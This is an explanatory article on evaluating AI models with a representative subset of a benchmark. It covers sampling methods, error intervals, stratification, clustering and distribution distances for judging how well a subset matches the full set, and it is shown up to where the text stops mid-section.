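# Evaluating a model on a representative subset of its data

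## What it means to evaluate a model on part of its data

Subset evaluation means testing an AI model on a small part of an evaluation set and using the results to estimate how it would have done on the whole set. An evaluation set is a collection of test cases, or items, such as multiple-choice questions, photographs to label, or jobs for an AI agent, like fixing a bug in a program. Evaluators usually run the model on every item, mark each answer and report the average. The complete collection is called the full set, and the smaller collection the model runs on is called the subset. Researchers also call subset evaluation benchmark compression, benchmark prediction or micro-benchmarking. A benchmark is an evaluation set that many people use to compare models.

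Teams evaluate a model on part of its data mainly to save money. An agent makes at least one model call at every step of a task, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper agent testing, puts the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks, at more than 2,200 dollars for the most expensive of three frontier models. At that price, testing two dozen versions of an agent costs over 50,000 dollars. Evaluation was already expensive before agents. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, note that evaluating one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a broad collection of language tests, took 4,200 hours of GPU time.

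Evaluators can use fewer items because items overlap in what they test. If nearly every model that can do one long-division problem can also do the next, the evaluator learns little from the second. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of well-known language benchmarks in which a subset of fewer than 20% of the items gave results close to those from the full set.

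### Choosing items, then inferring the rest

In every method, the evaluator first chooses items and then uses the model's results on them to estimate its result on the full dataset. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws, say, 100 items at random and reports the average. More elaborate methods also use existing information about the items, often the results of earlier models.

Source models are models that have already been evaluated on the full set of items. Their results fill a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, where each cell records how that model did on that item. A cell can hold a fraction as well as a simple right or wrong. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard attempt each of its 89 tasks five times, so each cell holds the fraction of attempts that succeeded. The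 target model is the one now being evaluated, and it runs only on the subset.

Suppose a full set has ten items, which fall into a group of three and a group of seven in the response matrix. Within each group, each source model gets either every item right or every item wrong. The evaluator tests the target model on one item from each group, and the model gets the item from the group of three right and the other wrong. The plain average is 50%, but weighting each item by the size of its group gives a better estimate, 30%. That estimate assumes that the target model's mistakes follow the same pattern as the source models', and two tested items are not enough to check this.

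Ling and colleagues write the general case this way. Let $U$ be the items of the full set and $Y_U$ the outcomes on them. An aggregation rule $G$, often just the average, turns the outcomes into the full result:

$$\theta_{\text{full}} = G(Y_U)$$

The evaluator collects outcomes only on a subset $S$ and may also have side information $Z$, such as the text of the items, a response matrix, or some cheap signal from the target model. A recovery rule $R$ produces the estimate:

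$$\theta_{\text{sub}} = R(Y_S, Z)$$

The goal is then

$$L(\theta_{\text{sub}}, \theta_{\text{full}}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{while} \quad C_{\text{sub}} < C_{\text{full}}$$

where $L$ measures how far the estimate is from the full result, $\varepsilon$ is the error the evaluator will tolerate, and $C$ is cost. In the ten-item example $Y_S$ is one right answer and one wrong one, $Z$ is the response matrix, and $R$ is the weighted average.

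$L$ is unknown for a new model, because computing it would take the full run that the evaluator wants to avoid. Researchers therefore test their methods on models whose full results they already have, and hide most of those results from the method. Zhang and colleagues collected complete results for at least 84 models on each of 19 benchmarks, treated some as source models and the rest as target models, and gave each method a target model's answers on at most 50 items. Passing such a test doesn't establish that a method will also work on future models.

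The other is what $C_{\text{sub}}$ includes. A response matrix with 100 source models requires 100 full evaluations, which the evaluator has to run unless somebody else has published the results. An evaluator who expects to test many target models can spread that computation across them, but this probably isn't possible for someone testing a single model.

The evaluation setup also has to stay the same. If the subset run uses a different prompt, judge or agent software, the score may change for reasons unrelated to the missing items.

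### Scores, rankings and failures

Whether an estimate is good depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer may need one model's score, for example to check it against a release threshold. A buyer comparing several models wants to know how they rank. An engineer fixing a model wants to know where it fails.

For scores the usual yardstick is the estimation gap, the absolute difference between the estimated score and the score on the full set. Zhang and colleagues average it over all target models. For rankings a common choice is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$ (tau). Take every possible pair of models and count the discordant pairs, meaning those that the subset puts in the opposite order from the full set. With $m$ models and $d$ discordant pairs, the formula in Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, comes to

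$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2d}{m(m-1)/2}$$

It equals 1 when the two orders agree completely, 0 when half the pairs are reversed, and −1 when all of them are.

Here are four invented models, with their scores in percent on a full set and the estimates from two different subsets, P and Q.

| Model | Full set | Subset P | Subset Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 81 | 90 |
| B | 76 | 75 | 84 |
| C | 75 | 76 | 83 |
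| D | 60 | 61 | 68 |
| Average estimation gap | | 1 | 8 |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.67 | 1 |

Four models make six pairs. Subset P wrongly ranks C above B but orders the other five pairs correctly, so τ is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Its scores are all within one point of the full scores. Subset Q has easier items and overestimates every model's score by eight points, but it ranks the models correctly. Q would be better for a buyer choosing between the models, but it would mislead a developer with a threshold of 80%, because model B would pass with an estimated 84% when its full score is 76%.

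Tau has a limitation too, because it ignores how far apart two models score. It counts the reversal of B and C, which are one point apart, the same as it would count a reversal of A and D, which are 22 points apart. Yauney and colleagues make the related criticism that people can't tell from one correlation for a whole group of models which comparisons are safe.

A model's overall score doesn't show an engineer which kinds of tasks it fails. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put together 544 prompts that people find easy and ran 18 models on them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception, which includes tasks like counting coffee mugs in a picture. A subset of 50 prompts would do little to reveal this, because a model that scores 97% would get only one or two wrong, too few to show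 a pattern.

The literature on subset evaluation is mostly about scores and rankings. The survey by Ling and colleagues covers 119 papers available by 9 August 2026, of which 101 propose ways to reduce the resources needed to evaluate language models and 18 study when a benchmark can be made smaller and how far to trust the result. A method counts as compression only if it recovers a score, a ranking or a decision from the full evaluation, or gives the uncertainty of its estimate. These criteria don't include finding where a model fails, and much of the work on that problem comes from other literature.

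### Three senses of "representative"

People who recommend a subset tend to call it representative, which can mean at least three things. The subset's inputs may resemble those of the full set, its score may match the full set's score, or it may contain an example of every kind of failure that the full set would expose.

A full set of 1,000 customer questions might contain 600 about billing, 390 about delivery and 10 about refunds in a foreign currency. If the target model gets 540 of the billing questions right, 312 of the delivery questions and none of the currency questions, its score on the full set is 85.2%.

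An evaluator draws 30 billing questions and 20 delivery questions, which nearly matches the mix of topics in the full set. If the model gets 43 of the 50 right, the estimate of 86% is also very close to its accuracy on the full set. But the subset has no questions about currency refunds, so the evaluator misses a mistake the model makes on every one of them.

A second draw with the same mix of topics might contain harder questions and give a score of 72%. The evaluator can see a question's topic before running the model, but often can't see its difficulty. Ling and colleagues similarly warn that items whose text looks diverse may still test much the same abilities. Evaluators can measure how much two collections differ using a distribution distance, which is zero when they match, but the distance reflects only the features used to compute it.

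A subset can also match the full dataset's score without representing its inputs. If the model answers 43 of fifty billing questions correctly, it gets the same 86%, even though the subset contains no delivery questions. The estimate happens to be right for this model, but it would be far too high for one that is equally good at billing questions and gets nearly every delivery question wrong.

Finally, the evaluator could take all ten currency questions and add 20 each from billing and delivery. The subset then includes every topic on which the model fails, but at its usual rates the model gets 18 + 16 + 0 = 34 of the 50 questions right, or 68%, which is 17 points too low. An evaluator who knows that the three topics make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the full set can weight the results accordingly and recover the correct 85.2%. However, this approach requires knowing in advance that currency refunds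 are a group worth sampling, so it can't be used to target failures that nobody has thought of yet.

### The full set is only a sample

Even if the estimate is exactly right, at 85.2%, it is still an estimate of the score on those 1,000 questions. Another 1,000 questions from the same customers would probably give a score a point or two different because of sampling error alone.

Yauney and colleagues built this difference into their experiments. They split each benchmark in half and chose their subsets from one half. This let them check whether a subset ranked models the same way as the half it came from, and the same way as the held-out half, which served as a new sample of the same kind of task. The held-out comparison is closer to what most people want from a benchmark, because few of them care about those particular questions for their own sake.

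Even when the items are fixed, the quantity being estimated is somewhat ambiguous, because many models give different answers when run twice. Ling and colleagues distinguish recovering the outcomes of one particular full run from estimating the model's expected accuracy over repeated runs. If the target is expected accuracy, the full run is itself a noisy measurement, so a subset estimate may be accurate even if it differs from the full run by half a point.

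Predicting performance in deployment is harder than estimating the full-set score. Customers change and the company launches products, so questions arrive that are unlike any of the 1,000. Neither a small estimation gap nor a full evaluation shows how the model will handle those questions. Where the full set misrepresents the questions asked in deployment, the subset does too, and it adds its own estimation error.

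### Compression and repair

Sometimes the full set's result isn't worth reproducing, because some questions have wrong answer keys or let a model guess the answer from the wording of the options. Removing these questions also makes the benchmark smaller. Ling and colleagues call this benchmark repair and distinguish it from compression, which succeeds when the score or ranking stays the same. Repair may, and often should, change both.

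Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its makers settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The research organisation FutureHouse later found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Several clean-ups followed, including *HLE-Verified* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026). There is now also HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

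Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page describes HLE-Diamond as "refined and updated", which suggests that its 1,000 questions were meant to improve on the original 2,500 rather than compress them. If so, a model's score on HLE-Diamond is not an estimate of its score on the original, and the difference between the two is not an estimation gap. An evaluator could also compress HLE-Diamond, and then its 1,000 questions would be the full set.

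Some methods fall between repairing a benchmark and compressing it. SMART, for example, filters items out of a benchmark and scores models on the rest. This resembles repair, but Ling and colleagues classify it as compression because its developers started from fixed benchmarks and checked that the filtered versions preserved the original ranking of the models. That check supports using the filtered set to rank models, but not using the filtered score to estimate the original average.

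## Random and stratified subsets, and how large they must be

Drawing items at random and averaging the results takes very little set-up, but Ling and colleagues note that small random subsets can have high variance, meaning that the estimate changes a lot from one draw to the next. The variance depends mainly on how many items the evaluator draws, and a short calculation gives the number needed for a given precision.

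### The standard error of a random subset

Suppose the full set has $N$ items and the target model would get a share $p$ of them right. The evaluator draws $n$ items, with every set of $n$ equally likely, and the model gets a share $\hat p$ of those right. Over many draws $\hat p$ averages to $p$, so the estimate is unbiased and its only error is random.

A single randomly drawn item, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. If the evaluator put each item back before drawing the next, the draws would be independent and their average would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. But nobody tests the same item twice. Each right answer that leaves the pool makes the next one slightly less likely, so any two draws have a small negative covariance $c$. An extreme case gives its size. If the evaluator draws all $N$ items, the total can't vary, so its variance $N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)c$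 must be zero, and $c = -\sigma^2/(N-1)$. For a subset of $n$ items this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)c}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The last fraction is the finite-set correction, which is close to $1 - n/N$. Since $p$ is unknown, evaluators use $\hat p$ in its place. The interval within 1.96 standard errors of $\hat p$ contains the full-set accuracy in about 95% of draws.

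If a model would score 80% on a full set of 10,000 items, a subset of 100 items gives a standard error of about 4.0 points and a 95% interval of plus or minus 7.8 points. With 1,000 items, the interval is plus or minus 2.4 points. Ten times as many items make the interval only about a third as wide because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

The next table uses the same formula to give the number of items needed for a chosen interval, again at 80% accuracy and rounded to the nearest ten.

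| Items in the full set | ±5 points | ±2.5 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 860 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 900 | 3,810 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 980 | 6,110 |

For a margin of error of ±5 points, the subset needs only about 50 more items when the full set is a thousand times larger. Narrowing the margin from ±5 points to ±1 point for the largest set takes about 25 times as many items. A claim that a method works with 1% of the data therefore means little without the number of items, since 1% could be ten items or ten thousand.

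The finite-set correction applies only when estimating the score on this particular full set. An evaluator who wants to estimate performance on new items of the same kind should leave it out, and then even a run on all 10,000 items has an interval of about ±0.8 points. These intervals are also not suited to comparing two models on the same subset, because the models' scores share part of the error.

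### Few items and extreme scores

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on the CLT with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 right, it runs from 85% to 105%.

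It also fails in a way that is harder to notice. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow.

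One replacement they recommend is the Wilson interval. It includes every accuracy $p$ for which the observed result would lie within $z = 1.96$ standard errors, with the standard error computed from that $p$ and not from the result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The other interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the updated beliefs about the accuracy follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

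For 20 out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%, which seems much more sensible than 100%. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. The choice hardly matters for 80 out of 100, where the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87% and the normal approximation gives 72% to 88%. Neither replacement includes the finite-set correction, so their intervals are somewhat too wide when the subset makes up a large part of the full set.

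### Stratified sampling

In a simple random draw, the mix of easy and hard items varies by chance. Suppose a model scores 95% on easy items, which make up 90% of the data, and 40% on the hard items that make up the rest. Its overall score is then 89.5%. A draw of 200 items contains 20 hard ones on average, but anything from 12 to 28 is common. With 28 hard items, the estimate is about 2.2 points too low on average.

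Stratified sampling removes this source of error. The evaluator divides the full set into groups, or strata, using something known beforehand, draws at random within each stratum, and weights each stratum's average by its share of the full set. Let stratum $h$ have $N_h$ items, of which the evaluator draws $n_h$, and let $W_h = N_h/N$. Then

$$\hat p_{\text{str}} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{str}}) = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}$$

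where $S_h^2$ is the variance of the outcomes within the stratum, roughly $p_h(1-p_h)$. Differences between strata no longer add to the error.

The evaluator still has to decide how many items to draw from each stratum. Proportional allocation follows the strata's sizes, giving 180 easy items and 20 hard ones here. Neyman allocation minimises the variance by making $n_h$ proportional to $N_h S_h$, so larger strata and those with more varied outcomes get more items. With standard deviations of 0.22 for the easy stratum and 0.49 for the hard one, the hard stratum gets about 40 of the 200 items. The table assumes the full set is large enough that the finite-set correction doesn't matter.

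| Sampling | Easy items | Hard items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 180 | about 20 | 2.2 |
| Equal allocation | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Proportional | 180 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Neyman | 160 | 40 | 1.7 |

A simple random sample would need about 280 items to match the proportional subset and about 310 to match the Neyman subset. Most of the gain comes from stratifying, with Neyman allocation adding the rest. The unweighted average under Neyman allocation would be about 84%, which is more than five points too low.

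Neyman allocation requires $S_h$, which depends on the model's accuracy in each stratum, and the evaluator doesn't know that accuracy yet. One option is to estimate it with a pilot. *ReLE* (2026), an evaluation system for Chinese language models, first tests 5% of each stratum and uses the results to allocate the rest. This is risky if the pilot is small. Suppose the evaluator tests five items from each stratum in the example above. The model has a 77% chance of getting all five easy items right. If it does, the easy stratum's estimated variance is zero, so a naive rule assigns all the remaining tests to hard items, and the final estimate comes out around 94% instead of 89.5%.

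Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, found the same failure on real data. They divided online comments into five strata by a classifier's confidence, with error rates from 31% in the least confident stratum to 2% in the most confident. With 2,000 labels, allocation based on a small pilot had a mean squared error almost 16 times that of ideal Neyman allocation, while equal allocation had only 1.2 times the ideal error. Their method updates its estimate of each stratum's variance after every label and stayed within about 8% of the ideal. They also warn that a rule designed for a precise average may give very few items to groups that matter for safety, and suggest a minimum number for each stratum.

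### Strata from a model's confidence

Stratification only helps if the strata separate items the model gets right from items it gets wrong. One way to form such strata is to use the model's own confidence. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on a range of image-classification tasks. They sorted the images into ten strata by how likely CLIP was to be right, based on its own confidence or that of a larger model. With the larger model's confidence, the mean squared error was about ten times lower than with simple random sampling on some tasks, but no lower on others. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when the confidence scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match the actual rate of correct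 answers. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommended proportional allocation as the default.

Later tests on language models show smaller gains. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked GPT-5.5 for an answer and a percentage confidence on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. They simulated marking only 200 of the answers. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 by the formula above, and would need about 250 marked answers to match proportional allocation with 200. Equal allocation was much worse than not stratifying because the confidence scores were very unevenly distributed, so most of the marked answers came from tiny strata.

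Random draws within each stratum and correct weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the confidence scores are inaccurate. Inaccurate scores only reduce the gain from stratifying.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, took the confidence from a smaller model instead. They grouped the questions into strata by how much the smaller model's ten answers to each one disagreed. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up multiple-choice benchmark, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, their approximate Neyman allocation had 83.7%, and the ideal Neyman allocation had 82.8%. These averages over five budgets are noisy. With 100 labels, the approximate allocation had a relative error five percentage points lower than the ideal one, which shouldn't happen except through chance or rounding.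 Across four benchmarks, their method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision.

These methods reduce the number of answers to grade, which matters if experts have to do the grading. But getting the target model's confidence on every item requires running it on the full set, which is the computation that subset evaluation usually tries to avoid. Using a smaller model's confidence instead helps only if that model takes much less computation to run. Yauney and colleagues compared several methods, including stratification by confidence and by subject, and found that plain random sampling was competitive with all of them from about 250 items on the larger benchmarks.

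### Items that come in clusters

Strata help because the evaluator draws from all of them. When items come in clusters and the evaluator draws from only a few clusters, the error grows. For example, a reading test might have five questions on each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions on it wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

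The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly two outcomes from the same cluster go together. It is 0 if knowing one result says nothing about the other, and 1 if the model always gets a cluster entirely right or entirely wrong. Drawing $m$ items from each chosen cluster multiplies the variance by the design effect:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3 and the evaluator uses all five questions on each of 20 passages, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 questions give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

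This problem arises when an evaluator draws whole passages, perhaps because each one takes a lot of work to set up, or wants to know how the model will do on new passages. It doesn't arise when the evaluator draws individual questions at random from the whole test to estimate the full-set score, even if a few of them share a passage.

Scores can vary much more between samples when many problems share a template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In the ten-template case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as with 100 templates but contained the true score only 51%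 of the time. Here $\rho$ was about 0.74, so the 100 problems gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding more problems from the same templates would hardly help. With 20 templates, going from five problems each to ten lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation $\rho$ was about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn from the whole set.

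The usual remedy, estimating the effect of clustering from the subset itself, is unreliable when the subset has few clusters. When Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole repositories, they contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Taking $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{\text{deff}}$ restored coverage to between 93% and 98% across both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier systems were nearly as good for planning as those of ten. Widening the interval this way was not enough for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

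### Choosing the size by simulation

In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) choose the size of a subset by Monte Carlo simulation. For each candidate size, they draw 10,000 random subsets, find the largest estimation gap among seven source models (which they call calibration models) for each one, and record the 95th percentile of these gaps. They increase the size in fixed steps until a step lowers this percentile by less than one point. They then draw one random subset of that size and use it for all later models.

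They applied this to the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The last column of the table gives 1.96 standard errors, calculated with the formula at the start of this section for the calibration model whose accuracy was closest to 50%.

| Benchmark | Full set | Subset | Reduction | Simulated 95% limit (points) | Formula (points) |
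|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 250 | 54% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1,500 | 89% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 400 | 70% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,500 | 88% | – | 2.4 |

With the finite-set correction, the classical formula gives the same numbers as the simulation, although Das and colleagues object that classical formulas assume an infinite population, independent draws and a single metric. The match between formula and simulation suggests that the published limits are for the worst single model, since the largest of the seven gaps in each draw would usually be somewhat bigger. For plain accuracy, an evaluator could probably skip both the simulation and the seven full runs. Simulation is more useful for metrics that have no simple formula.

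The stopping rule is also somewhat arbitrary. Smaller steps would each bring a smaller improvement, so the search would stop earlier. The rule also isn't designed to reach any particular precision, which is why the limit for IFEval is about twice the one for MMLU.

At the chosen sizes, stratifying by subject or instruction type gave about the same average gap as simple random sampling. Das and colleagues attribute this to the subsets already being large enough. But proportional stratification removes the same share of the variance at every size, so a more likely reason is that these categories only weakly predict which items a model gets right.

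On the calibration models, the largest gap in the final subsets was 2.62 points, on GSM8K. On four other models, most of them larger, the gap was at most 2.32 points. The method did worse on models compressed to four-bit precision for use on laptop chips. A compressed version of Phi-4-mini scored 62.35% on the whole of IFEval but 54.18% on the subset, a gap of 8.17 points. Das and colleagues attribute this to the combination of compression and IFEval's open-ended tasks. That seems unlikely, because a random subset drawn without regard to the model should be as reliable for a compressed model as for any other with similar accuracy. An unlucky draw isn't a good explanation either, because the gap is more than three standard errors. A difference in software or settings between the full run and the subset run might explain it.

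## Measuring how far a subset's distribution lies from the full set's

A random subset resembles the full set on average, but any single draw may not, and many subsets aren't random. Someone who inherits 100 hand-picked items can't use the standard error to judge them, but can measure how far their distribution lies from the full set's. This usually takes little compute because it needs no answers from the target model. How well the distance predicts the model's score depends on which features of the items are used to calculate it and how abruptly the model starts to fail as the items change.

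### What to compare

Labels and other metadata, such as an item's topic, language or length, are the simplest features to compare. An embedding holds more detail. It is a list of numbers, often thousands, that a neural network assigns to a text or image so that similar items get similar numbers. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) embedded each prompt together with its reference answer or grading tests. The evaluator can also describe an item by its column in the response matrix.

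Features close to the final result are generally better for comparing a subset with the full set. In *Bridging the climate to energy data gap*, van Duinen, van der Wiel and colleagues (2026) chose a few simulated years of weather to represent 180 in models of the power grid. They compared the years by wind power, solar power and electricity demand instead of raw weather, because a turbine's output grows with the cube of the wind speed, so a small difference in wind can make a large difference in power. By the same reasoning, earlier models' answers to a question should be more useful features than its wording.

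Models' answers are good features for items only if they come from enough models. Yao and colleagues learned item features from the answers of 12 models at a time, then checked whether different groups of models led to the same similarities between items. The rank correlation between the similarities was 0.92 on the most stable benchmark and 0.30 on the least stable. When they used the same method to select 80 prompts from 35 benchmarks, the average relative error was 5.0% with text embeddings and 14.1% with the learned features.

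Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, point out that a subset can cover the centres of all the clusters in an embedding and still underrepresent common properties, such as a colour scheme or a material, that don't correspond to the clusters. A distance also usually weights every input equally, so irrelevant inputs can obscure differences in relevant ones. Iooss (2021), in *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models*, suggests first finding out which inputs affect the outcome and using only those.

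### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

For labels, the natural choice is total variation. Let $s_c$ be the share of the subset in category $c$ and $u_c$ the share of the full set. Add up the absolute differences and halve the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(S,U) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |s_c - u_c|$$

The customer questions in the first section were 60% billing, 39% delivery and 1% currency refunds, and one subset was 60% billing and 40% delivery, with no currency refunds. The total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share, (0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01. This is the share of the subset that would have to change category to match the full set.

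Total variation requires only counting the items in each category, but it treats all categories as equally different. It also doesn't work for embeddings, since hardly any two are identical. If every item is its own category, each of the $n$ items in the subset has a share of $1/n$ in the subset and $1/N$ in the full set, so the formula gives $1 - n/N$ for every subset of size $n$. A good subset of 100 items from 10,000 and a terrible one both get 0.99. According to *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009), the usual estimate of total variation from samples isn't guaranteed to approach the true value, however large the samples are.

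The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart items are. Picture each collection as a pile of sand with a total weight of one, spread evenly over its items. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work means weight times distance moved. If $\gamma(x,y)$ is the weight that a plan moves from subset item $x$ to full-set item $y$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them, then

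$$W(S,U) = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_{y \in U}\gamma(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

The plan must move exactly $1/n$ out of each subset item and $1/N$ into each full-set item. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, use this Wasserstein distance to define when a randomly chosen citizens' assembly represents a population. They call a panel $\epsilon$-representative of some feature if the distance between the panel and the population is at most $\epsilon$.

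With a single numerical feature, the transport plan with the least total movement matches values in sorted order. The evaluator can therefore sort both collections and average the absolute differences between matching quantiles, as *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) does to choose data. If the subset has values 2 and 6 and the full set has 1, 3, 5 and 7, then 2 is matched with 1 and 3, and 6 with 5 and 7. All four differences are 1, so the distance is 1.

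With more features, finding the plan that moves items the least total distance means solving a linear program. For 100 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, the plan has 1.4 million possible moves. More seriously, when the data spread out in many dimensions, random subsets get closer to the full set very slowly as they grow. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes roughly $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as many items. Most subsets of a practical size will therefore look far from the full set, so the distance does little to distinguish good subsets from bad ones.

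The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the cost. It projects all the items onto a random line, computes the one-dimensional distance there, and repeats this for many lines. The usual version uses $W_2$, which squares the distances moved and takes a square root at the end. With $L$ random directions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$,

$$\mathrm{SW}(S,U) = \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_2^2(\theta_l \cdot S,\ \theta_l \cdot U)\right)^{1/2}$$

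where $\theta_l \cdot S$ is the list of positions of the subset's items along line $l$. Each term needs little more than sorting. The random lines add some noise: van Duinen and colleagues found that repeated calculations varied by about 5% with 50 lines and 2% to 3% with 200.

Slicing can also understate a difference that lies in one direction. Suppose the subset is an exact copy of the full set, shifted by a distance $v$. In $D$ dimensions, the sliced distance is $v/\sqrt{D}$ on average over all lines, because most random lines are nearly at right angles to the shift. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 3% of $v$.

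### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, replaces the moving plan with average similarities. A function called a kernel, $k(x,y)$, gives the similarity of two items. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the subset, plus the average within the full set, minus twice the average between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(S,U) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,x' \in S} k(x,x') + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{y,y' \in U} k(y,y') - \frac{2}{nN}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_{y \in U} k(x,y)$$

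MMD is easier to compute than the Wasserstein distance because it requires no optimisation. The average similarity within the full set takes the most computation, with almost 100 million distinct pairs for MMLU, but it is the same for every subset and needs computing only once. Some software leaves out the similarity of each item to itself, which removes a bias when both collections are independent samples. The resulting estimate can be negative, so the evaluator should check which version the software uses before comparing values.

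A common kernel is the Gaussian one, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, use the same kernel for a different measure and note that a small width can amplify noise, while a large one makes all pairs look similar.

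As the kernel width $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, each item resembles only itself. If all the items differ, the squared MMD then becomes $1/n - 1/N$ whichever items the evaluator chose, which is how total variation fails too. When $\sigma$ is very large, the squared MMD is close to the squared distance between the subset's average and the full set's, divided by $\sigma^2$, so a subset of only middling items could match a full set of extremes. A popular compromise, the median heuristic, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of items. This is a sensible default, but it may not suit the differences that affect a model's score.

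The energy distance avoids the choice of width by using plain distances:

$$D_E^2(S,U) = \frac{2}{nN}\sum_{x \in S}\sum_{y \in U}\|x-y\| - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,x' \in S}\|x-x'\| - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{y,y' \in U}\|y-y'\|$$

As Iooss notes, the energy distance is a special case of MMD, obtained by putting $k(x,y) = -\|x-y\|$ into the MMD formula. It takes the same amount of computation as MMD. Its weakness is that it depends on the features' scales. If one feature is a question's length in characters and another is a rating from 1 to 5, length will determine almost the whole distance unless the evaluator rescales the features first.

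### From a distance to a score error

Under certain assumptions, a small distance guarantees a small error in the score. Let $f(x)$ be the target model's accuracy on items with features $x$. The average of $f$ over the subset, $\bar f_S$, is used to estimate its average over the full set, $\bar f_U$, so the error is $|\bar f_S - \bar f_U|$.

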